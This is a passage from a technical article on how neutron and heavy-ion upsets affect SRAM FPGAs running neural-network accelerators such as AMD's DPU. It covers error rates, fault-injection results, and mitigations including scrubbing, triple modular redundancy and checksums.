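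This corrected value is much closer to the 3.02 × 10⁻¹⁵ that *Neutron Radiation Beam Results for the Xilinx UltraScale+ MPSoC* (Anderson, Leavitt and Wirthlin, 2018) reports for block RAM in the Los Alamos beam. Both results are at least two and a half times AMD's figure of 9.82 × 10⁻¹⁶, so an engineer who needs a cautious estimate should not rely on AMD's figure alone.

For configuration memory, Anderson and colleagues obtained 2.52 × 10⁻¹⁶ cm² per bit, close to AMD's figure and 37% above the ChipIr result. The gap is wider for the whole device, where their upset count corresponds to a cross-section of 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ cm², or 2.7 times the ChipIr value. The two gaps differ because Anderson and colleagues divided by all 212 million bits in the configuration file, whereas the ChipIr figure implies about 109 million. A cross-section per bit should therefore be multiplied by a bit count from the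 same source. With only 109 million bits, for example, the estimate of 890 FIT for the XCZU9EG's configuration memory would fall to about 550.

### Several cells at once

As cells shrink, the cloud of charge from a particle covers more of them, and a single event can flip two or more, which is called a multi-cell upset. Chatterjee notes that a cloud of fixed size would affect about nine times as many cells at 16 nm as at 28 nm. But multi-cell upsets made up a smaller share of all upsets at 16 nm, because the narrow neck of each FinFET limits how much charge neighbouring transistors share. *Characterization of Single Bit and Multiple Cell Soft Error Events* also reports that both single-bit and multi-cell upsets became rarer as the technology advanced.

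The location of the flipped cells matters as much as their number. FPGAs organise configuration memory into frames, blocks of about 3,000 bits that the chip reads and writes as units. Each frame on the XCZU9EG carries error-correcting code that can repair one flipped bit. The code cannot repair two flips in the same frame, called a multi-bit upset. Manufacturers reduce this risk by interleaving, or placing physically neighbouring cells in different frames. A particle that flips two neighbours then causes one correctable error in each of two frames.

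Manufacturers usually keep the physical layout secret, so researchers must infer which flips came from the same particle. They measure the distance between every pair of flipped bits in the memory's address order. Unrelated upsets produce a broad spread of distances, while upsets in physically neighbouring cells produce the same few distances repeatedly. Upsets from two separate particles can still look like one multi-cell upset by chance. *A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns* (2025) proposes to remove these false cases by pairing the memory with a detector that records when and where each particle arrives.

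In the ChipIr test, Agiakatsikas and colleagues reported that about 4% of upsets in configuration memory were multi-cell, although their breakdown by shape adds up to 5.9%. These upsets came in five patterns of at most three bits each, spread over two to eight frames. None of the more than 2,000 events flipped two bits in the same frame, but the true share of such events could still be up to about 0.15%. AMD's own tests found that 99.99% of events were correctable. In *Single Event Upsets Under 14-MeV Neutrons in a 28-nm SRAM-Based FPGA*, Fabero and colleagues (2020) found larger events, of up to eight bits, in an older 28 nm chip exposed to 14.2 MeV neutrons.

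Heavy ions test interleaving more severely than neutrons do. Lee and colleagues found that in the same 16 nm family, heavy ions caused about a tenth as many two-cell upsets as single-cell ones. One of the most frequent patterns was two flips in the same frame, eight positions apart. The absence of multi-bit upsets at ChipIr is therefore good evidence that interleaving works in cars and aircraft, where neutrons dominate, but it is not good evidence for satellites.

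The 7 nm Versal chip did better in this respect. Mayo and colleagues found no sign of paired flips within a frame, and no event larger than four bits. At the highest LET, 62.4, two-cell upsets were slightly more common than single ones (1,071 against 1,028). But ions like these are rare in space, and the team estimates that in geosynchronous orbit two-cell upsets would occur only about 1% as often as single ones, both in normal conditions and in the worst week of a solar flare. Low supply voltage is also a concern, because other tests of SRAM from this generation produced events of up to 50 cells near the minimum voltage.

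Interleaving also gives little protection when a particle hits control circuitry instead of the memory cells. In *Identifying Radiation-Induced Micro-SEFIs in SRAM FPGAs*, Pérez-Celis, Thurlow and Wirthlin (2021) used three neutron tests to look for small functional interrupts that change several bits at once. They found these interrupts in the configuration memory and block RAM of three Xilinx families, and warned that they can defeat both error-correcting codes and triplicated circuits.

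## Upsets in configuration memory

A bit flip in configuration memory alters the circuit itself, so the hardware no longer works as designed even when the image and weights are correct. The fault lasts until the bit is rewritten. At 30 images per second, an accelerator would process 108,000 images on the altered circuit in an hour, though many of the results may still be correct.

*FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) calls configuration upsets the dominant failure mode of SRAM-based FPGAs. The better argument for this is that they affect the circuit before they can be repaired. Configuration bits control the switches and tables all the time, so the circuit is already wrong when a repair mechanism detects the flip. In block RAM, error correction can fix a flipped bit as the circuit reads the word, before the wrong value reaches the arithmetic. The paper's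 own reason is that configuration memory makes up most of the stored state. This is a weak argument for newer chips, since block RAM produced 72% of the upsets in the ChipIr neutron test of the 16 nm XCZU9EG.

Libano, Rech and colleagues (2021), in *How Reduced Data Precision and Degree of Parallelism Impact the Reliability*, tested whether faults persisted in accelerators exposed to the neutron beam at Los Alamos. Whenever an accelerator gave a wrong output, they ran the same image again and counted the fault as transient if the second output was correct. They recorded no transient faults in about 64 hours of beam time, equivalent to some 3 million years at sea level.

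### Upsets in look-up tables

A two-input LUT stores an AND gate as four bits, one for each combination of inputs. Suppose a particle flips the third:

| Inputs | AND gate | After the upset |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 |

The output now copies the first input and ignores the second. If the gate was meant to pass a data bit only when a "valid" signal on the second input was 1, it now passes the bit every time. Flipping the second entry instead makes the output copy the second input, flipping the fourth holds the output at 0, and flipping the first makes the output 1 whenever the two inputs match.

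In a six-input LUT, a single bit flip changes the output for one of 64 input combinations. If all combinations were equally common, a LUT running at 325 MHz would give about 5 million wrong outputs per second. In a real design, some combinations never occur. For example, if the circuit uses only four of the six inputs and holds the other two at fixed values, 48 of the 64 bits have no effect.

### Upsets in the routing

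Each wire in the routing gets its signal through a programmable switch that selects one of several sources. The effect of an upset depends on how the switch uses its configuration bits. For example, if an upset connects the wrong source to a wire that carries the bit worth 64 in an eight-bit activation, the activation can be off by 64.

If the flip turns off the transistor that links the wire to its source, the connection breaks and the wire typically settles at a fixed level. If it settles at 0, an activation of 5 is unaffected, but 100 becomes 36. If it settles at 1, 100 is unaffected, but 5 becomes 69.

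If the flip turns on a second transistor, it connects two signals. This causes problems only when the signals have different values. Their sources then drive the wire in opposite directions, and the stronger source usually determines the wire's value. The other signal may then be wrong everywhere else it goes.

In some switches, several configuration bits instead form a number that selects the source. A flip changes the number, so the wire carries a signal from the wrong source, perhaps one bit of an unrelated activation. If the new source is an unused wire, the effect is much like a broken connection.

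In *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025) measured how often such faults matter on AMD's DPU. They first located the part of the configuration memory that holds the DPU. In each trial, they flipped one random bit in the configuration file, loaded the file onto a Zynq UltraScale+ board and ran 500 images. They ran 5,000 trials for each of 14 image-classification networks. The table shows the share of flips that led to each result.

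| What the bit configures | No effect | 1–50 images misclassified | More than 50 misclassified | Halt or crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUTs | 84.7% | 11.4% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Interconnections | 81.9% | 3.9% | 13.2% | 0.7% |
| Flip-flops | 88.3% | 4.5% | 6.7% | 0% |
| All bits tested | 86.07% | 5.92% | 6.61% | 1.12% |

The small remainder changed the network's confidence but none of its classifications. The flip-flop row covers bits that set how flip-flops operate, not the values they hold. The overall crash rate is higher than the rate for any single resource type, including those left out of this table, so the breakdown is not fully consistent.

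Flips in the interconnections were four times as likely as flips in LUTs to cause more than 50 misclassifications. This may be because a LUT upset has an effect only when one combination of inputs occurs, whereas a broken or misdirected wire can corrupt a signal on every clock cycle.

### How one bit can disturb many neurons

The largest DPU engine, the B4096, processes 8 pixels, 16 input channels and 16 output channels at once, which takes 2,048 multiplications per clock cycle. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, needs about 4 billion multiply-accumulates per image, so each multiplier performs roughly 2 million, spread over all the convolutional layers.

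An upset that breaks one multiplier can affect one-sixteenth of the output channels at one-eighth of the pixel positions, or about one in 128 of the neurons in each of these layers. An upset in the shared control logic, such as an address counter, could affect all the neurons. In a pipeline that gives every multiplication its own hardware, a broken multiplier damages only one connection.

Buccellato and colleagues' results suggest that the pattern of failures depends more on the DPU than on the network it runs. The pattern was similar across their 14 networks, which ranged from 3.5 million to 143.7 million parameters. When the team flipped bits in software copies of the same networks, without a DPU, the results varied widely between networks.

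The software tests also produced milder failures. Of the configuration flips that had any effect, 90% caused at least one misclassification, and another 8% caused a halt or crash. In software, the corresponding misclassification rates were 50% for flipped weights and 25% for faulty activations. The comparison is imperfect because the software copies used 32-bit floating-point numbers and the DPU used eight-bit integers. Still, flipping a stored weight is a poor way to simulate a broken multiplier, because the multiplier handles thousands of weights.

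A lasting fault can be hard to notice from outside. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, tested a shared engine called Tensil on a small Zynq UltraScale+ chip, the XCZU3EG, by having it classify images drawn repeatedly from a set of ten. In one block of 100 inferences, the first 61 answers were correct and the remaining 39 were all "bird", although the set contained no birds. The answers kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds, and the operating system reported no fault.

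The sequence ended only when the test software reloaded the FPGA on schedule. The next block failed to complete, so the team could not establish whether the reload had cleared the fault. They also could not establish whether the fault was in configuration memory, because a corrupted constant in external memory, a stuck accumulator or a damaged instruction stream could have produced the same answers.

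### All bits, essential bits and critical bits

Most configuration bits have no influence on a particular design. AMD's Vivado software marks the ones that might matter as essential bits. According to AMD's *Understanding the Soft Error Mitigation Requirement* (2025), these bits define the design's function, so changing one may make the circuit misbehave, while changing any other bit has no effect. A critical bit is one whose upset does change the output.

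In *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation*, Agiakatsikas, Foutris and colleagues (2021) implemented a B4096 design on the XCZU9EG. Vivado marked 59,281,993 of 143,015,456 configuration bits (41.45%) as essential. A small example design in AMD's guide has the same total number of configuration bits, but only 707,717 (0.49%) are essential.

In Memon and colleagues' accelerator, 13,222,948 of 30,876,800 bits (42.8%) were essential, a similar percentage to the DPU design. But its chip is much smaller, so it has fewer than a quarter as many essential bits. With the same sensitivity per bit, it would also have fewer than a quarter as many upsets in them, despite the similar percentage.

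Agiakatsikas and colleagues used their essential-bit count to estimate that neutrons in the beam altered the DPU's circuit about once every seven classification runs (0.14 configuration upsets per 1.7-second run). The team did not use scrubbing, which rewrites configuration memory during operation, so each flip remained through later runs until the next reset.

Finding the critical bits requires fault injection, which takes much longer than listing the essential ones. Each trial took Buccellato and colleagues about 10.5 seconds, most of which was spent reloading the chip. At that speed, testing all 59 million essential bits of the XCZU9EG design on one board would take almost 20 years, so engineers test a random sample instead. If 14% of injected faults cause a failure, 5,000 trials estimate that share with a statistical uncertainty of about one percentage point either way.

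Many injection tools choose their targets from AMD's list of essential bits. Tuzov, de Andrés and colleagues note in *BAFFI* that most of these tools treat the list as a black box. An engineer may then learn what share of the bits is critical but not which part of the accelerator needs protection.

Whether a bit is critical also depends on the test images and the definition of failure. A LUT entry may affect the output for one image and go unused for another, so testing with more images will usually reveal more critical bits. More bits are critical if failure means any change in the output scores than if it means only a change in the predicted class.

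### From upsets to functional errors

The device vulnerability factor is AMD's term for the share of configuration upsets that cause a functional error. AMD puts it at 5% for a typical design and at most 10% in the worst case, mainly because any one design leaves most of the routing unused.

For the XCZU9EG, Vivado's count is about 143 megabits. At AMD's rate of 5 FIT per megabit, the calculation for New York is:

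143 megabits × 5 FIT per megabit = 715 FIT of upsets

715 FIT × 5% ≈ 36 FIT of functional errors

| Bits counted | Number of bits | Upset rate |
|---|---|---|
| All configuration bits | 143.0 million | 715 FIT |
| Essential bits in the DPU design | 59.3 million | 296 FIT |
| Critical bits, if 10% of all bits | 14.3 million | 72 FIT |
| Critical bits, if 5% of all bits | 7.2 million | 36 FIT |

A rate of 36 FIT means one functional error about every 3,200 years on a single chip, or one about every 28 hours across a million chips running at once. At 40,000 feet on a high-latitude route, where the neutron flux is about 500 times higher, a single chip would have an error roughly every 56,000 flight hours.

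These results use Vivado's count of configuration bits. If 5% of upsets cause functional errors, the other estimates for this chip, about 178 million and 109 million bits, would give error rates of 45 and 27 FIT.

The vulnerability factor is a larger source of uncertainty. AMD's 5% figure describes a typical design and cannot apply to the small example in AMD's guide, where only 0.49% of the bits are essential. The DPU design uses far more of the chip, and about 12% of its essential bits would have to be critical for 5% of all bits to be critical.

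Buccellato and colleagues' result of 13.93% is higher than AMD's maximum, but the two figures are compatible because the team flipped bits only in the part of the memory that holds the DPU. If that part made up 40% of the memory and flips elsewhere caused no errors, about 5.6% of all upsets would cause an error.

Altera's *SEU FIT Report* uses much higher factors for Altera FPGAs, calling 25% "reasonable" and 50% "conservative". Its calculator separately identifies the bits that a design uses. If the factors apply only to those bits, 25% of the DPU design's essential bits would be about 10% of all its configuration bits, the same as AMD's maximum, and 50% would be about 21%. For a large accelerator without fault-injection results, 10% is therefore a safer assumption than 5%.

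### Numerical precision

Reducing the precision of a network's numbers allows smaller multipliers and adders, which need fewer configuration bits, so fewer particles hit a bit that matters. But each remaining bit of a number accounts for a larger part of its value, so a fault on one wire tends to change the result more.

Libano and colleagues measured both effects in 2021 with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They built three versions of it on a 28 nm Zynq-7000 chip, each with 95% accuracy. For the beam test, they used 100 images that the network classified correctly without radiation. They called a wrong output tolerable if the predicted digit stayed the same, and critical if it changed.

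| Version | Resources used | Cross-section for wrong outputs | Share of errors that were critical | Cross-section for critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 100 | 100 | 7% | 7 |
| 16-bit floating point | about 60 | 78 | 18% | 14 |
| 8-bit integer | 36 | 28 | 15% | 4 |

All values except the percentages are relative to the 32-bit version, which is set to 100 for resources and wrong outputs. The last column is the product of the two before it. For the same fluence, the 8-bit version had 72% fewer wrong outputs than the 32-bit version, but only about 40% fewer wrong classifications. The 16-bit version had fewer wrong outputs than the 32-bit version, but about twice as many wrong classifications.

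The number formats help explain this. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale, and 23 fraction bits. Flipping the last fraction bit of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the top exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Sign and exponent bits make up 28% of a 32-bit number and 37.5% of a 16-bit one, so a random fault in the shorter format is more likely to do serious damage.

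An eight-bit integer has no exponent, which limits the largest possible error, but it also has few bits that are too small to matter. When Libano and colleagues ignored output errors of up to 1%, the cross-section for tolerable errors fell by 43% in the 32-bit version, by 8% in the 16-bit version, and not at all in the eight-bit version.

The team also calculated the mean number of runs between radiation failures at sea level:

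runs between failures = 1 ÷ (cross-section × flux × time per run)

The 32-bit version would complete 0.61 × 10¹⁵ runs per failure and the eight-bit version 4.08 × 10¹⁵, or 6.7 times as many, partly because the eight-bit version was almost twice as fast. These figures count every wrong output as a failure. If only wrong classifications count, the ratio falls to about three.

An earlier study, *Understanding the Impact of Quantization, Accuracy, and Radiation on the Reliability* (Libano, Wilson and colleagues, 2020), took quantisation further by reducing the weights in the convolutional layers of a similar network to a single bit, representing either −1 or 1. The fully connected layers kept their original precision. A change in a single-bit weight always reverses its sign.

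The team injected about 11 million faults into the configuration memory of an XCZU9EG and combined the results with AMD's cross-section per bit. The estimated cross-section was 39% lower with one-bit weights, but the share of errors that changed the predicted digit rose from 26% to 38%, so there would be only about 11% fewer wrong classifications.

The one-bit weights also reduced the network's normal accuracy from 93% to 88%, which was a much greater cost. For a network with accuracy a, Libano and colleagues combined ordinary mistakes and radiation in one formula:

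correct runs per failure = a ÷ (1 − a + cross-section × flux × time per run)

At sea level, the radiation term for these designs was negligible, at around 10⁻²⁰. The original network classified about 13 images correctly for every mistake, and the quantised network about seven. Lower precision is therefore worthwhile only if accuracy stays almost the same.

The formula understates one danger because it treats every run as independent. A car's software can often recover from an isolated mistake by comparing several camera images. Recovery would be harder if a configuration upset made the network miss the same object in every image.

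Both studies used tiny networks, and newer results suggest that their shares of critical errors do not apply to larger accelerators. In Buccellato and colleagues' eight-bit DPU, almost half of the configuration flips that had any effect made the network misclassify more than 10% of images. In Agiakatsikas and colleagues' beam test of a DPU, only 46 of 2,932 wrong outputs changed the predicted class, but that test included block RAM, where the team estimated about four times as many upsets as in the configuration bits. Eight-bit arithmetic still needs a smaller circuit than 32-bit arithmetic, but the network, the engine and the kind of memory all affect how serious each error is.

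### Parallelism

Adding multipliers makes an accelerator faster but gives particles a larger area to hit. Libano and colleagues (2021) compared two extreme designs of the eight-bit digit network on the XCZU9EG. The smaller design reused a single processing element in each layer. The larger design had a separate element for every operation, so each layer took one clock cycle.

| | One element per layer | Fully parallel |
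|---|---|---|
| LUTs used for logic | 1,400 | 212,000 |
| Relative cross-section | 1 | 133 |
| Share of errors that were critical | 16% | 17% |
| Runs between radiation failures | 0.65 × 10¹⁷ | 5.00 × 10¹⁷ |

The cross-section grew almost exactly in proportion to the resources used, which increased 130-fold by the team's count. The share of critical errors hardly changed because both designs used the same precision. The fully parallel design never crashed, which the team attributed to its lack of a central control circuit that could get stuck.

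Despite its larger cross-section, the parallel design completed more than seven times as many runs per failure because it was over 1,000 times as fast. Libano and colleagues concluded that accelerators should be as parallel as possible. This is sound advice if the accelerator always runs at full speed, because matching the parallel design's output would take about 1,000 copies of the small design, with a combined cross-section nearly eight times that of the parallel one.

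A camera in a car, however, delivers images at a fixed rate. While an accelerator that finishes early waits for the next image, particles continue to strike its configuration memory. Because the upsets persist, one that occurs during the wait can corrupt the next result. The formula should then use the interval between images, which is the same for both designs. If the small design can keep up with the camera, it will have 133 times fewer failures per hour and per image.

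Eight-bit arithmetic also has a smaller benefit at a fixed image rate, because its higher speed no longer helps. The 32-bit version then produces about 3.6 times as many wrong outputs as the eight-bit version, instead of 6.7 times as many, and about 1.7 times as many wrong classifications.

Speed is more valuable on a satellite that loads a fresh configuration, processes a batch of images and switches the FPGA off, because a faster design leaves the loaded circuit exposed to upsets for less time. For a car that runs continuously, the better choice is usually the smallest circuit that is accurate enough and meets the deadline for each image.

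## Repairing or avoiding configuration upsets

The basic defence against configuration upsets is scrubbing, which finds flipped bits and rewrites them while the device runs. It repairs the circuit but does not correct results already produced. Designers who need more protection add redundant copies of the circuit, add checks on the arithmetic, or choose a chip whose configuration cells rarely flip.

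### Scrubbing

On AMD's FPGAs, a controller can go through the configuration memory frame by frame while the accelerator runs. For each frame, it:

1. reads the bits through the chip's configuration port;
2. recalculates the frame's check bits and compares them with the stored ones;
3. works out from any mismatch which bit has flipped;
4. inverts that bit and writes the frame back.

The XCZU9EG has about 48,000 frames. Each frame's code can locate only one flipped bit, so a second code calculated over many frames helps reveal errors the frame codes miss.

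In readback scrubbing, the controller reads each frame before deciding whether to rewrite it. One version compares each frame with a correct copy in protected memory, so it can repair any number of flipped bits. It needs extra storage, and it can be slow if the controller is outside the chip. The neutron tests in *Identifying Radiation Induced Micro SEFIs in SRAM FPGAs* used an external controller that took 2.5 seconds to check and repair an Artix-7 chip and 9 seconds for the XCZU9EG.

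Blind scrubbing overwrites every frame from the stored copy on a fixed schedule, without reading the frames first. It is simple and repairs multi-bit upsets, but it keeps no record of the upsets, and a fault in the stored copy or the configuration port can damage a healthy circuit. Hybrid scrubbing combines a fast on-chip controller that repairs single flips with a slower external controller that rewrites any frame the first cannot repair. The external controller is more useful in orbit than in a car, because heavy ions in orbit sometimes flip two bits in a frame.

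Published figures suggest that an on-chip controller repairs an upset in tens of milliseconds on average. For their beam test of a DPU on the XCZU9EG, Agiakatsikas and colleagues estimated that AMD's controller could correct about 1,700 upsets a minute, or one every 35 milliseconds, while the ChipIr beam caused about eight a minute, or one every 7.5 seconds. The estimate was not tested in the beam, because the team switched scrubbing off to avoid removing nearly all the upsets they wanted to study. Austin, Major and colleagues report similar figures for an older 28 nm Artix-7 chip in *Single-event upset simulation and detection in configuration memory*, with an average of 23 milliseconds to repair a single flipped bit and a maximum of 150 milliseconds for any fault.

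At 30 images per second, an upset could affect about one image in a 35-millisecond window, or up to 270 images in the external controller's 9-second cycle. Both times are easily short enough to keep up with the upsets, because even at 40,000 feet the XCZU9EG would have a configuration upset only about once every 2,800 hours.

The controller is small, adding 319 LUTs to a circuit of about 108,000 in the DPU design. It can also fail, since it is built from the same vulnerable logic. AMD's *Solution Reliability* (2025) gives its maximum failure rate as 3 FIT on single-die UltraScale+ chips such as the XCZU9EG, and 23 FIT on a large multi-die chip from the previous generation. The 3 FIT is acceptable on the XCZU9EG, where an unprotected design has an estimated 36 FIT of functional errors. A faulty scrubber could still write bad data across the chip, so a cautious design counts the frames corrected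 in each pass and stops the scrubber if the number is implausibly high.

### What scrubbing leaves behind

Suppose an upset disconnects a wire in a multiplier and the scrubber repairs it 35 milliseconds later. By then, the multiplier may have produced thousands of wrong products that later layers have already used. The network can therefore misclassify the image it was processing, even though the circuit is repaired before the classification comes out.

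After the configuration is repaired, the next image flushes the bad data out of a simple pipeline. Circuits that feed their output back into themselves are harder to clear. If an upset makes an address counter jump ahead by 64, it stays 64 ahead after the repair because it calculates each address from the previous one. An upset that wrongly turns on a memory's write signal can also replace good weights with bad ones. Error-correcting code does not catch this, since the memory calculates the check bits from the wrong data.

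Cora, Vacca and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SEU Detection and Recovery in FPGA-Based AI Accelerators*, make the same objection to relying on scrubbing alone. They also argue that AMD's controller is too slow for real-time inference and limits the clock to 100 MHz. However, the controller in the ChipIr design ran at 200 MHz next to a DPU at 325 MHz, so the clock limit does not apply to every design.

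To recover fully after the repair, the system must therefore reset the registers, reload the weights and process the image again. Reloading the whole chip does most of this at once, but Cora and colleagues measured reload times of about 13 seconds for a 20 nm Kintex UltraScale board and about 15 seconds for a board with the XCZU9EG. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers more than 350 metres in 13 seconds, which is too long for a braking system to be without its camera.

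### Triple modular redundancy

Triple modular redundancy (TMR) hides the error while the scrubber does its work. Three copies of a circuit process the same inputs, and a voter passes on the value that at least two of them produce. If each copy has a probability p of being wrong at a given moment, and the copies fail independently, the probability of a wrong vote is:

3p² − 2p³

When p is 1%, the vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

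Without repair, TMR has a shorter mean time to failure than a single copy. Suppose a single copy runs for an average time T before it fails. With three copies running, the first failure comes after T/3 on average. The vote then depends on both remaining copies, and one of them fails after another T/2 on average, for a total of 5T/6. TMR without repair still helps on a short mission, when the probability p that a copy fails is small.

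With scrubbing, a second copy has to fail before the first is repaired. If each copy had 36 FIT of functional errors and each repair took 35 milliseconds, the chance of this would be less than one in a trillion for each first failure. Even at 40,000 feet it would be about one in three billion. (This assumes that the repaired copy also gets its registers back in step with the others, usually by voting on the stored values as well as the outputs.)

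Such coincidences are so rare that they hardly matter, so the failure rate depends on single upsets that cause the vote to fail. Three copies at 36 FIT each would have 108 FIT of upsets that disturb at least one copy. If one in a hundred of these also disturbed a second copy or the voter, about 1.1 FIT of failures would remain, a 33-fold improvement over the single circuit. If one in ten did, the improvement would be only about threefold.

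TMR roughly triples the logic a design uses. Cora and colleagues triplicated a small RISC-V processor, which increased its LUTs from 1,088 to 3,219 and its flip-flops from 1,042 to 3,180. Three copies of a large accelerator may not fit on the chip. The DPU that Agiakatsikas and colleagues tested uses 39% of the XCZU9EG's LUTs, 57% of its block RAM and 55% of its DSP blocks. Three copies would need 118% of the LUTs, 172% of the block RAM and 166% of the DSP blocks, before adding any voters. A designer would have to choose a smaller engine or a larger chip.

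### Single upsets that defeat the vote

The voter is a weak point, because an upset in its own LUTs can corrupt the output even when all three copies are correct. Designers can triplicate the voters too, but the three signals eventually have to become one. Shared clocks and resets are another weakness. If all three copies use one clock wire, a pulse on it can disturb them all at once.

A routing upset can also corrupt two copies at once, leaving two of the three inputs to the vote wrong. Design tools often mix the copies together to keep wires short, so wires from different copies may pass through the same switch, where a flipped bit can connect them. Placing each copy in its own region of the chip reduces the number of shared switches, but the signals still have to meet at the voter.

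Small functional interrupts called micro-SEFIs can have the same effect. A particle can flip a control bit that clears or scrambles a whole LUT used as memory, or cause a pulse on a reset line that affects every flip-flop connected to it. If that line serves more than one copy of the circuit, the vote among the copies fails.

Micro-SEFIs are rare, but their number depends on the design. *Identifying Radiation Induced Micro SEFIs in SRAM FPGAs* reports 16 micro-SEFIs and 7,628 ordinary multi-cell upsets in one neutron test of a Kintex UltraScale chip. It also reports 120 micro-SEFIs that changed six bits each on an Artix-7 chip filled with copies of a small control circuit, where ordinary six-bit multi-cell upsets were only twice as common.

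Scrubbing may not fix a micro-SEFI. When the researchers tried to reproduce the Artix-7 events by injecting faults, they succeeded for only about 13% of them. They suggest that the others came from brief pulses or from control bits that users can't read. A scrubber can't repair a bit it can't read, so only a full reload would clear a fault in those bits.

### Four processors on the International Space Station

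A flight experiment by Austin and colleagues at Montana State University, published in 2025, shows how redundancy and scrubbing work together. Their computer, RadPC, puts four identical processors on one Artix-7 FPGA, with a voter that compares their outputs at set points in the program. AMD's controller scrubs the configuration memory in the background. Two payloads, each with two of these computers, went to the space station. One stayed for five months and the other for 13. (The paper's abstract gives 13 months for both.)

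The fourth processor keeps a majority vote possible while another is under repair. If only three outputs agree, a separate microcontroller reloads the part of the FPGA that holds the processor that disagrees, and a memory scrubber copies correct data into it from the others. If two agree and the other two differ from them and from each other, the microcontroller and scrubber repair both of the differing processors in the same way. For any other disagreement, including a two-against-two tie, the microcontroller reloads the whole FPGA and the program restarts.

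The team's radiation model predicted about 46 configuration upsets per chip per day under a quiet Sun. About nine of these would hit essential bits and cause three or four processor faults. The flight did not test this prediction cleanly because the computers also injected a fault every 10 seconds, and overwritten memory, communication problems and frequent power cycles confused the records.

One computer on the five-month payload reported six configuration faults that the controller could not correct. They didn't disturb its normal operation, and the next power cycle cleared them. The team could not reproduce the faults on the ground by flipping single bits at every address the controller allows, and concluded that radiation had probably hit bits that the controller cannot access. A single particle may instead have flipped two bits in the same frame. The frame's code can detect such an error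 but not repair it, and single-bit injections would not reproduce it.

One payload also suffered a fault that seemed to involve several processors at once. The voter repeatedly triggered repairs to processor 0, but the disagreement always returned. The team reproduced this pattern in the laboratory by damaging the voter's inputs from the other three processors. The voter then received the same wrong value from all three, so it kept reloading the one processor whose output was correct. Only a reload of the whole FPGA ended the cycle. The match suggests that the fault in orbit was in or near the voter, although the flight data cannot prove it.

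In the ground tests, 2.25% of 2.2 million single-bit injections caused a visible processor error, and the system recovered every time. The share of harmful bits may be higher, because the controller probably repaired some flips before they could cause an error. Some single injections disrupted two of the four processors at once and forced a full reload, so a fourth copy does not remove the risk that one upset will defeat the vote.

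### Protecting only the sensitive parts

Neural networks tolerate many small errors, so a designer may be able to triplicate only the parts where faults usually change the answer. Malik, Suvizi and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated Integrity Replica*, looked for these parts in LeNet-5, a small image classifier with two convolutional and three fully connected layers. They simulated bit flips in the results of individual multiply-accumulates. The convolutional layers mostly absorbed the errors, while errors in the fully connected layers more often changed the predicted class.

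Every misclassification in the test also came from errors in the largest products, which were the top 30% in the first fully connected layer and the top 17–18% in the other two. Together these make up only about 5% of the network's multiply-accumulates.

These results are a poor guide to configuration upsets, because an upset that damages a multiplier corrupts every result it calculates, not just one. In *Soft Error Mitigation for Deep Convolution Neural Network on FPGA Accelerators*, Li, Ge and colleagues simulated both kinds of fault in larger convolutional networks. A single wrong weight or activation had little effect on accuracy, but when one processing element in about 6,000 was faulty, two of the three networks lost more than 20% of their accuracy.

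A designer can triplicate a single layer's hardware in a pipeline such as FINN's, where each layer has its own circuits, but not in a shared engine such as the DPU, which runs all the layers on the same circuits.

Li and colleagues propose a lower-overhead method for shared engines, which are often briefly idle, for example at the edges of an image. During this idle time, their design feeds known test values to all the processing elements and compares the results. If one element's result differs from the majority, the design sets that element's output to zero until a reload can repair it. A full test of an eight-bit multiplier and a 16-input adder tree takes 272 clock cycles, and even the network with the least idle time had about 6,800 spare cycles per image.

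Setting the output to zero works because a missing contribution does much less harm than a large false one. In the simulations, one network stayed above 90% accuracy until about one result in 30 was zero. With large false values, it fell below 90% when about one result in 6,000 was affected. The extra circuitry needs up to 17% more LUTs and 9% more flip-flops, compared with at least 200% more for TMR. However, the test finds a fault only after it has occurred, so the network may already have misclassified an image. Li and colleagues also simulated faults by changing values in software rather than injecting faults into a running FPGA.

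### Checksums

A checksum can catch an error during the calculation, before it reaches the next layer. Cora and colleagues built one into an accelerator with a 14-by-14 grid of multipliers. Each multiplier holds one weight, inputs move across the grid, and running totals move down the columns.

To test a column, the accelerator sets all its inputs to 1, so the column's output should equal the sum of its weights. It then sets all the inputs to −1 and adds another −1, which should give the negative of the sum, minus 1. Separate adders have already calculated a reference sum while the weights were loading. The accelerator subtracts this reference from the first output and adds it to the second. Without a fault, the results are always 0 and −1.

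For a column with weights 3, −2 and 5, the reference sum is 6:

| Condition | First result | Second result | After comparison with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 6 | −7 | 0 and −1 |
| The weight 3 has become 7 | 10 | −11 | 4 and −5 |
| A broken adder always adds 1 too many | 7 | −6 | 1 and 0 |

The pair of answers also indicates the type of fault. In binary, −5 is 4 with every bit inverted, and −1 is 0 with every bit inverted. A wrong weight always produces such a pair, and reloading the weight fixes the fault. The answers 1 and 0 are not inverses of each other, which points to damage in the circuit. The system then reloads the accelerator's part of the FPGA and continues from the last correct multiplication.

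The test adds three clock cycles to each matrix multiplication, which increases the running time by at most 0.6%. Cora and colleagues report 0.31% extra circuitry, but in their resource counts the accelerator grows from 3,912 to 4,294 LUTs on one board, an increase of about 10%, which is still far less than triplication would add.

Reloading the accelerator takes about 14 milliseconds on the Kintex UltraScale board, roughly as long as AMD's controller needs to find an upset on a chip of the same family. The main advantage of reloading over scrubbing is therefore that it keeps a detected error out of the next calculation.

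To measure the detection rate, the team injected 20,000 faults into the configuration bits of the multiplier grid, one at a time. On average across four networks, the checksum caught about 94% of the faults, including many that changed the network's confidence but not its answer.

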